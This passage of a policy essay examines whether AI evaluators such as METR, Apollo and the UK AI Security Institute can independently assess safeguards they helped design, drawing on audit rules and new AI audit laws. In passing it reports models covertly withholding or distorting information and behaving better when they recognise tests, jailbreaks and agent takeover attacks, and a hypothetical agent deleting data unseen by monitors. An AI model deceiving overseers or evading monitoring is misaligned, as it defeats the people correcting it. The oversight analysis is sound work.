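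SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is becoming involved in the same way. It published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report, and by October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next report. Academic journals similarly tend to send a revised paper back to the referees who requested the changes, which is sensible because those referees know what they asked for. If the paper later turned out to be wrong, it would be less sensible to ask them whether the journal should have published it.

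### Advice on methods and policies

An evaluator may advise a developer on how to run a test instead of running it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an example involving gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in areas such as biology or hacking, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be harmful. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat this, so OpenAI asked several, including METR, to review its methods and results and recommend changes. The process took several weeks. OpenAI changed the final training procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others.

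OpenAI describes part of the reviewers' task as confirming its claims, so they were confirming results from a procedure they had helped to change. The record of recommendations reduces the problem, because a later auditor could use it to see which parts of the method came from outside. Suppose somebody turned gpt-oss into a much better hacking tool than OpenAI had thought possible. An investigator would have to ask whether the harmful training had been thorough enough. A reviewer that had called for the procedure OpenAI used would be a poor choice to answer. So would a reviewer that had unsuccessfully asked for a tougher procedure, because it would have an interest in showing that it had been right.

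METR has assessed OpenAI several times since, but on other questions, so its advice about gpt-oss probably matters little. Its work on OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents probably matters more. One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined that system from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

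In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators for them to work inside the company. According to the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of the monitoring. METR would then be well placed to check whether the summer's fixes work, but less well placed to judge whether its own summer review had missed something worse.

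Evaluators may also have advised on a policy. METR did early work on responsible scaling policies, in which developers commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. If METR now assesses whether a developer has kept such a commitment, its earlier work should hardly affect the answer, because that is mostly a question of fact. But a developer could keep every commitment and still release a dangerous model, and METR would then have to consider whether it had helped promote the wrong kind of policy. State auditors who agree to accounting rules before auditing the accounts face the same difficulty.

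### Government institutes that test again

The clearest example of an evaluator reporting weaknesses and then testing the repaired system is the UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. This continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and the August release of the model GPT-5. The institute tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested them again. The two teams met about once a week.

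The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its rules, and others to further train the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. OpenAI also used the institute's universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on many harmful requests, to measure and improve its monitoring. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a new universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

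The institute was partly judging the results of its own reports. It had good evidence of improvement, since attacks that once worked had stopped working. But testing the monitoring against the institute's own jailbreaks could not reveal attacks the institute had never thought of.

It seems much easier for a tester to report a weakness they missed in an AI system's safeguards than for an accountant to report a bad audit opinion. An accountant who finds an error in accounts they audited last year has usually found their own mistake, whereas a tester who breaks a repaired safeguard has done the job well, though they may be slightly embarrassed at having missed the weakness the first time. Reporting would be harder if the institute had publicly vouched for the safeguards before somebody else broke them.

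The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is only a partial example of an evaluator that helps with a system and then assesses the result. In July 2025 it worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws, which it initially thought attackers could not use. On further analysis, it combined them with an attack that takes over the AI agent, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day but does not report that CAISI tested the fix. CAISI reversed its initial opinion of the flaws without difficulty, perhaps because nobody had yet relied on it.

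FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the US institute's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered tests both before and after release. In 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The British institute had already worked with Anthropic before the original version's release, so it was testing an update to a model it knew. Nothing suggests that this earlier work affected the results, which included jailbreaks that got the model to give answers it should have withheld.

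### Joint research and repair work

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has also worked with OpenAI to reduce such behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the two organisations built tests for covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They also trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

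In November 2026, 14 months later, Apollo agreed to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are to assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' intentions:

- training did not encourage subversion
- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

The models are probably different from those in the 2025 project, since the new assignment covers a selection of current public and unreleased ones, but the methods may overlap more. If OpenAI trained any of these models with a method developed from the 2025 one, Apollo would be assessing training that it had helped to design. If Apollo reuses its 2025 tests, it will miss whatever those tests miss. It is unclear whether OpenAI has used such a method, whether Apollo will reuse its tests, or whether any of the six people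 worked on the earlier project.

The fourth claim overlaps with the earlier work regardless of the answers. The 2025 results depended on being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning. Apollo must now judge whether that reasoning would reveal subversion. If it concludes that it would not, that would weaken Apollo's own published results as well as OpenAI's case for safety.

This does not prove that Apollo is biased. Both organisations were open about the limits of the joint project, and a researcher who has studied scheming closely should be better at finding it. The connection resembles the French mining case, in which a general opinion came before a judgment about particular mines. It would be closer to *Procola* if Apollo had to decide whether the joint method had made a released model deceptive. Another evaluator ought to answer that question.

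Goodfire, another of the four, studies what happens inside AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to find faults and improve alignment, meaning how well the models behave as intended. Goodfire will publish its findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. His view is reasonable because Goodfire will both find faults and help repair them, much like the continuous monitoring that GAO rules out for auditors.

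The work may still be extremely useful, and it becomes a problem only if somebody later treats Goodfire's opinion of the finished model as independent. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire would have a reason to please OpenAI if it hoped for a better offer, but turning down that much money is also some evidence that it values its freedom.

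An evaluator's first assessment can involve it in the work it assesses later. Transluce will spend six weeks this year examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and the two organizations intend a follow-up of about eight weeks, with more access, in early 2027. If OpenAI fills the gaps that Transluce finds in the first assessment, then in the follow-up Transluce will be assessing tests written to its own recommendations.

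### Evaluators with other business

The consulting firm Accenture became an evaluator through a commercial partnership. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

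On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack and evaluate the models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

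Selling and using Claude comes close to self-review in one respect, although it falls outside the scale of prior involvement because it does not amount to advising Anthropic on its safeguards. An Accenture consultant who recommends Claude to a bank has presumably judged it safe enough for the bank. If Faculty then found a serious weakness, the consultant would have to explain that recommendation to the client. Under the accountants' code, Accenture could not dismiss the problem on the grounds that Faculty is a separate business. In Accenture's favour, Anthropic argues that the firm knows how companies use AI in practice, which an evaluator working only in a laboratory might not.

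The more obvious difficulty is that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. If Anthropic's whole share went to Accenture, Accenture would receive an average of at least $200 million a year. That is probably a small part of Accenture's income, since the firm can train 30,000 people on one supplier's models, but it could matter a great deal to Faculty.

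According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justifies paying Accenture directly for now by the urgency of the work, but says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

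Pooled funding would remove the fee but not Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In an open letter published the same day, more than 100 AI researchers asked for evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with the developers, a condition Accenture does not meet.

METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic expected METR to pay for its own embedded work. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, though such ties are harder to assess than a consulting contract.

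### Whether any evaluator approves a release

Developers can release a model without the consent of any of these evaluators. OpenAI describes outside assessments as additional evidence that helps inform its decisions, and Anthropic states that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. The strongest documented involvement is therefore helping to design or repair something, as the table shows.

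| Earlier work | Strongest form of involvement | What the same evaluator assesses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's risk reports | Recommended changes | The revised reports, then risks from inside the company |
| METR on the gpt-oss tests | Recommended changes | Other questions about OpenAI |
| METR on OpenAI's monitoring | Reported test results | The monitoring again, if the two agree on terms |
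| UK institute on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Reported test results | The same safeguards after each repair |
| Apollo on training against scheming | Helped design a training method | Whether training encouraged subversion |
| Goodfire on OpenAI's training runs | Helps to repair models | The same training runs |
| Accenture's Claude business | None on the scale | Claude's alignment and safeguards |

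Advice can still work as approval when managers rely on little else, but that does not seem to have happened in the cases above. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, so the British institute's opinion was one of several. METR finished its March reviews weeks after Opus 4.6 was released to the public, and counted the lack of major incidents during that time as evidence of safety. METR's agreement with Anthropic about the size of the risk did not amount to agreement that Anthropic should take it.

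It is harder to know how much weight managers privately give an outside opinion. Transluce's planned follow-up may help, because OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how evaluation results affect release decisions.

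## How AI evaluators and developers separate advice from assessment

Several of the evaluators in the last section may soon have to assess work they helped with. For now, they keep advice and assessment apart mainly through their own staffing rules and their contracts with developers. Most of these rules and contracts are meant to protect trade secrets or to stop a developer from suppressing bad news. Few deal with self-review directly, though some reduce it as a side effect.

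### The barrier inside METR

The six METR employees inside Anthropic work separately from the rest of METR. According to the French technology site Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot access the team's work.

METR already kept its projects separate. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that when a developer lends METR an unreleased model, only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. Everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and the evaluation team works on a secret copy of METR's code.

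METR's barrier is a sensible way to stop colleagues from learning what the embedded team knows. To prevent self-review, it would have to stop colleagues who have advised Anthropic from influencing the team's conclusions. Suppose that in 2027 one of Anthropic's AI agents deletes research data and the monitoring system misses it. The METR employee who spent three weeks attacking that system in March 2026 could not read the team's files on the incident. But Clubic describes no rule that would prevent that employee from joining the team, or prevent the team from judging a colleague's tests too leniently.

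The barrier may also deprive METR of useful knowledge. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May, drew on evidence from its previous review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report. METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. If people outside the embedded team wrote these reviews, they could have accepted an argument that a colleague in Anthropic's offices knew to be wrong. Like the auditors in Joe and Vandervelde's experiment, they might be as reluctant as their colleagues to find fault, without having their colleagues' knowledge.

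Anthropic has a strong reason to enforce the barrier because a leak could help a competitor. Both the company and the evaluator would lose less if someone on the team quietly reviewed a colleague's old advice. METR could address this by excluding the people who did the earlier work from any question about it, while letting the team interview them as witnesses.

### Who controls what the public reads

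Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's findings but can still require redactions. Reuters reports that these may cover only narrowly defined kinds of information, and that METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

METR had much less freedom at OpenAI in June, when it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict editorial control over embedded evaluators as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

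The right to publish mainly protects an evaluator that wants to criticise the developer, and does less to make an evaluator disclose its own mistakes. If METR had underrated a weakness in March, it could leave that mistake out of a report even if Anthropic had no influence over the text. Publication still helps indirectly, because an outsider who can see the evidence may spot the mistake.

Evaluators newer to Anthropic have fewer rights. The company plans three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level, and Anthropic will consider promoting it once SecureBio finishes its current review. Clubic reports that Anthropic first wants to see whether new partners can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. Those checks are reasonable, but SecureBio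 is reviewing a company that will then decide how much access to give it. This is a self-interest threat even if SecureBio receives no money.

Even an established evaluator like METR has to consider whether developers will invite it back. After their investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research said they had worried that their report might deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stood by their findings. A contractual right to publish would not remove the worry about future access as long as developers can refuse the next investigation.

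### What OpenAI kept control of

OpenAI kept more control in the agreements it signed on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI, as Reuters, Clubic, Mother Jones and thezvi describe them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees |
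| Information the developer may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and, with some exceptions, model architecture | Anything that OpenAI considers technically infeasible to share, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
| Unfavourable findings | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

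Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also argued that interviews with employees matter because they help outsiders find their own blind spots. Such interviews seem especially important when an evaluator has an earlier opinion to defend. In the March case, the engineer most likely to tell the investigators that their tests were poor might not be on the approved list.

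Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired accused the company of retreating from the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. One of them, Tomek Korbak, has first-hand knowledge of such work because he was the technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. But like Graham at the FDA, he is in a dispute with the organisation he criticises. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a small pilot, but the terms still fall well short of what Altman promised.

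Some of these restrictions could reduce self-review, because an assessor who meets only approved employees has fewer chances to give casual advice. But if Apollo logged every conversation, investigators would know what advice it had given, and OpenAI would not need to choose which employees Apollo meets.

According to Mother Jones, in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research team. It could exclude anyone who had helped design the training under assessment, or it could exclude a known critic. Someone with no stake in the result should decide who joins the team.

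A narrow assignment can also keep an evaluator from assessing its own earlier work. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, within which METR sets its own priorities. But the developer has to agree to the assignment and may limit its scope to avoid awkward questions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader assessment. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main function.

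### The ban on other commercial business

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, lists five conditions that evaluators want in these contracts: independence, a range of evaluators with different expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. At a minimum, an independent evaluator cannot be owned or governed by an AI company, have "other significant commercial business" with one, or accept rewards that depend on its findings.

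The letter's ban doesn't cover unpaid advice. The university group from the March case would meet all of the letter's conditions and could investigate its own tests in September. It could also do so under the ban on selling advice that Kalkar and colleagues propose. METR would apparently meet the letter's conditions too, however often it had commented on Anthropic's reports.

The signatories also want evaluators to "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest". This could cover free advice, but only if the evaluator recognises its advice as a conflict, and people are poor judges of their own impartiality. An explicit rule would be safer, such as requiring evaluators to disclose any advice they gave on the system, paid or unpaid, and to let someone else judge it. As written, the second condition may do more to prevent self-review. If several organisations assess the same developer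 and can publish their disagreements, one that never advised on the filter can contradict the one that did.

The letter's signatories include employees of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who signed in a personal capacity. Their organisations could benefit from a rule that excludes consulting firms but permits free advice. There is no evidence that this explains the letter's wording, and it would be hard to write a useful letter without people who assess AI systems.

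The letter has no legal force. Reuters reported in October that more than 200 researchers had signed it. The signatories want the conditions to become enforceable standards. They give AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, as an example and cite work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early uses of it. Such terms bind a developer only if it agrees to them, and it can look for an evaluator that does not insist on them.

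### Cooling-off periods when evaluators are scarce

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues stay closer to the accountants' rules. They propose cooling-off periods, registers of conflicts of interest and limits on non-audit services, but they worry that there are too few qualified auditors.

A cooling-off period could quickly use up the supply of auditors, as METR's record shows. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the models METR has evaluated, with dates, and marks those it evaluated in partnership with a developer. Between August 2024 and June 2026, METR never went much more than seven months without publishing an evaluation of an OpenAI model in partnership with the company. A one-year cooling-off period that applied to the whole organisation and restarted with every evaluation would have barred METR from auditing OpenAI throughout that time.

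If the period applied only to individuals, METR could send other employees, provided it had enough. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That should help it hire, but it can't quickly increase the number of people who have spent years evaluating frontier models.

A fixed exclusion period also works poorly for AI because models change faster than the methods for testing them. By the following March, the developer in the hypothetical case might have replaced the model but still be using the evaluator's set of attacks. Tying the exclusion to the work itself would make more sense, as the SEC does for accountants who move from a client to its audit firm.

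Limits on non-audit services would miss unpaid work if they covered only paid work, as the open letter does. A register of conflicts could include unpaid work without reducing the number of available evaluators. METR's public list of its work already provides some of this information. It shows, for example, that METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring in March, but it identifies the person involved only as "a METR staff member", and it omits casual advice. A register would be more useful if it gave names and included advice that never led to a report.

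### Separating the tests from the judgement

Alternatively, one organisation could run the tests and another could decide what the results show. In September, the March evaluator would hand over its data and explain its methods, and a second organisation would judge whether the tests had been good enough.

At present, one evaluator can do both, as METR did in its May review of Anthropic's report.

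METR did not always present itself as a judge. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its top priority was the science of evaluation, and it left open whether governments or other outside bodies would carry out evaluations. METR could go back to supplying measurements for another organisation to assess, but only if there were one capable of assessing them.

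The judge would need considerable technical skill. METR warned in June that its measurement of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete depended heavily on how METR chose to handle the results. A judge who could not follow those choices would have to trust METR on them, and the separation would achieve very little. The judge would also need the power to order new tests. Otherwise it could find that the March evaluator had measured web-page attacks accurately but never learn that attacks through email attachments worked better.

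The split might also weaken over time, because a judge that had accepted a method in one report would have its own opinion to defend in the next. It is also unclear who would enforce the separation. A developer that hired both organisations could replace a demanding judge, but the independent fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose could appoint the two organisations separately.

### The comparison with bank examiners

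Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic.

Bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it, as Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Large banks also have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, according to Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell would rather have METR's team than not, but expects its six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

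Rotation matters most when evaluators might otherwise review their own work, but the terms that Reuters and Clubic describe set no date for METR's six employees to rotate out. Suppose an Anthropic engineer asks one of them in January whether a small change to the monitoring looks all right. The evaluator says she sees no problem, the engineer makes the change, and neither records the conversation. If an AI agent gets past the monitoring in June because of that change, the evaluator would be investigating her own advice, which she might not remember giving.

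Engineers are likely to ask an evaluator for advice if she has access like a colleague's. She could refuse to answer, but they would then tell her less, and she is there mainly to learn what they know. Recording her advice seems better than forbidding it. If she briefly noted in January that she had advised on a change, investigators in June would know that somebody else should assess it.

Rotation would also give the evaluator a reason to write down her doubts before someone else found them. The Argentine loan officers became more accurate as a handover approached, but they worked for a bank that could reward or punish them, and Anthropic's evaluators have no such employer. A successor from another organisation would probably be freer to contradict her than one from METR, because METR's own reputation would be at stake.

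Replacing an evaluator means losing what she has learned. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI shows that even a few extra days can matter. The investigators planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. A team that left too soon might never have known what was missing. To reduce this loss, the outgoing evaluator could overlap with her successor for a few weeks and remain available as a witness.

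To protect trade secrets, one proposal in the October negotiations would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make rotation between developers harder. This would be manageable for an assignment of a few months, but over several years evaluators would be left with one company's practices as their main standard of comparison and a growing amount of their own advice to defend.

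### METR's donors and friends

Much of the public argument about METR's independence is about its donors and its staff's personal ties. These would raise questions even if METR had never had access to Anthropic's models.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes an accusation by Kevin Bass, a Substack writer. Bass claims that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, which both support METR. Protos did not check the claim. It cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife had donated up to 0.8% of Anthropic to a non-profit vehicle. At the company's valuation in May, that stake would be worth more than $7 billion.

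Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that he does not benefit from them personally. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Neither reply fully settles the matter, because a foundation can want its shares to rise to have more to give away. But Bass would also need to show that METR's donors had influenced its findings, or at least that METR had reason to fear losing their support if it criticised Anthropic.

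METR takes no money from developers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to charge for usage. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the condition on shares if none of its evaluators owns any, but it studies the newest models and so depends on developers for some of its material.

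Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Accountants would call this mainly a familiarity threat. Disclosing the ties was the right first step, but readers still cannot tell whether the people with the closest ties worked on the reviews.

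The threats from METR's donors and friendships need different remedies from self-review. Replacing all its donors would still leave METR judging its own March tests, while having another evaluator judge them would not change METR's donors or friendships. As with company auditors, one could in principle tell the threats apart by where the leniency appears, but METR has published too few reviews of Anthropic for that.

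## What laws and standards require of AI auditors with earlier ties

METR and Anthropic can change the agreement that sets METR's terms. A few laws now set rules that an auditor and a developer cannot waive, though most of these laws cover financial ties more thoroughly than earlier advisory work. As of late 2026, the European rules for auditing online platforms already apply, and the American rules described below start to apply between 2027 and 2029.

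The laws mainly cover regular audits of companies' legal compliance. They often would not cover someone who investigates an attack at the developer's request. A developer could therefore hire the March evaluator for the September investigation even where the law barred that evaluator from the year's compliance audit.

### The European 12-month rule

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. This applies to an AI developer only if it runs such a service. Unlike the American laws below, the article sets a fixed period for earlier advice.

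An organisation may not do the audit if, in the previous 12 months, it provided the company with non-audit services related to the matters under audit. It must also promise not to provide such services for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives examples of non-audit services in its introductory paragraphs, including training, maintaining systems, and advising on internal controls. Another example is checking the company's compliance for its own internal purposes, even if the auditor only ran a one-off test of how well the company moderates content. Such a test is enough to disqualify an auditor for a year, although reporting a test result is one of the weaker forms of involvement in the scale set out earlier. Having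 audited the company's accounts does not disqualify an auditor.

The rules do not mention whether the company paid for the earlier work. An evaluator that worked for free might argue that it had not provided a "service". This argument seems weak, since companies normally pay for such tests and the evaluator has the same findings to defend whether or not it was paid.

A platform may hire several organisations to audit different parts of its business, but each of them, including any subcontractor, must be independent. The March evaluator therefore could not join the audit, even just to trace the attacker's route through the logs. The auditors could still ask it questions, because Article 37 allows them to consult third parties if they list those parties in the report. The independence rule is stricter than the accountants' code, which lets the original firm keep most of the work while a second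 firm reviews the affected part.

Article 4 of the European Commission's regulation requires the platform to check that an auditor meets these conditions before choosing it. The Commission suggests that the platform review its past contracts with the auditor. This would probably miss a recommendation that an evaluator made for free over a video call, and a platform that wants a friendly auditor has little reason to search further.

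The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, the kind of certifier that may not give design advice on the medical devices it assesses. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* that these bodies review only high-risk AI systems, such as facial recognition. The review covers the technical documents and how the developer built the system. The general-purpose model in the March case would not normally go through such a review.

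### Illinois requires independence but does not define it

Illinois was the third American state to impose safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year. The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), but the audits do not start until 2028.

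The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

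The act requires an "independent audit" without defining independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The act has no rule about earlier advice or design work, requires no cooling-off period, and does not limit how many years an auditor can stay.

The auditor must describe how it manages conflicts of interest and disclose any that the people who worked on the audit had. If the evaluator's lead took part, she would probably have to disclose her March advice. If the evaluator sent other employees instead, it could argue that none of them had a conflict, and readers might never learn that the evaluator had called the release reasonable.

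The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". One could reasonably read this to include the accountants' rules on self-review, but the legislature did not name any standards, and auditors of AI safety plans have had little time to agree on standards of their own.

Illinois legislators seem to have worried more about auditors' competence than about their independence. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that the bill would not prevent his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments followed within about a week, and the final act requires auditors to have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of the most advanced models.

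The experience requirement excludes unqualified auditors, but it also favours organisations that have already worked with developers, since they are the most likely to meet it. The act separately requires developers to explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and test their safeguards. An evaluator could do this assessment and testing before a release, then audit the developer's compliance a few months later.

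### California's rule on auditing one's own work

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is the stricter of the two on self-review. From 1 January 2029, only auditors registered with the state may audit the controls that a developer needs to comply with state law.

A registered auditor may not do an audit that requires it to evaluate its own work. This covers anything the auditor had a material part in designing, building or running for the company, and the clause lists an "assessment" as an example. The ban has no time limit and applies whether or not the company paid for the work.

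The word "assessment" matters most for the March case. The evaluator designed and ran the tests for the developer, so it could not do an audit that had to cover whether those tests were adequate. It is less clear how the rule applies to the filter, because the evaluator only recommended it and the developer's engineers built it, but a detailed enough recommendation might count as material design.

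However, AB 1405 also requires auditors, where appropriate, to describe measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. If describing a remedy alone made it the auditor's own work, the auditor could not return the next year to check whether the company had fixed the problem. The legislature can hardly have intended this, so recommending the filter was probably not enough to disqualify the evaluator.

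The Digital Services Act likewise requires auditors to recommend remedies when they find that a platform has not complied, and Illinois auditors may do so. All three laws therefore have the same gap as the accountants' code, which lets auditors later check advice they gave during an audit.

AB 1405 is weaker when people change jobs. An auditor may not assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months. After that, an engineer who wrote the developer's filter could apparently help to audit it, because the auditing firm itself did not design it. The SEC's rule for accountants who join their old employer's auditor is better, since it bars them from auditing any period they worked on, however long ago. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The signed version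 only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of these rules, so they don't have to follow two sets. But if an accounting firm and a specialist evaluator have the same history, one could count as independent and the other not.

The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate trusted auditors, called independent verification organisations. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies. The agency must consider whether an organisation manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the developer's control. An organisation may charge the developer a market rate but may not accept pay that depends on the result. The law does not mention advice an auditor gave earlier, though the agency could add a rule about it.

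Under the signed law, using these organisations is voluntary, and an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case. An earlier version of the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model. That would have made certification much closer to approval and given the certifier more to defend after an accident.

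Neither California law requires developers to have an audit. Illinois does, but AB 1405 probably doesn't cover audits under Illinois law, since auditors register by listing the California laws they work under. A developer in San Francisco could therefore get its mandatory Illinois audit from an evaluator that California's rules would bar from doing a voluntary one.

### One evaluator under each rule

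Suppose all these laws are fully in force and all apply to the developer. The March evaluator tested the model, recommended the filter and advised on the release without pay. Six months later, the developer chooses it for a compliance audit that must cover the filter and the tests. The table shows whether the evaluator could accept, and whether the answer would change if the developer had paid for the earlier work or if 18 months had passed instead of six.

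| Law | Unpaid, six months ago | Paid, six months ago | Unpaid, 18 months ago | Clause that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Almost certainly no | No | Yes, unless another conflict remains | Article 37(3)(a)(i), on non-audit services in the previous 12 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably yes | Probably yes, if the developer owes it nothing | Probably yes | Section 10(d), on financial interests and pay that depends on results |
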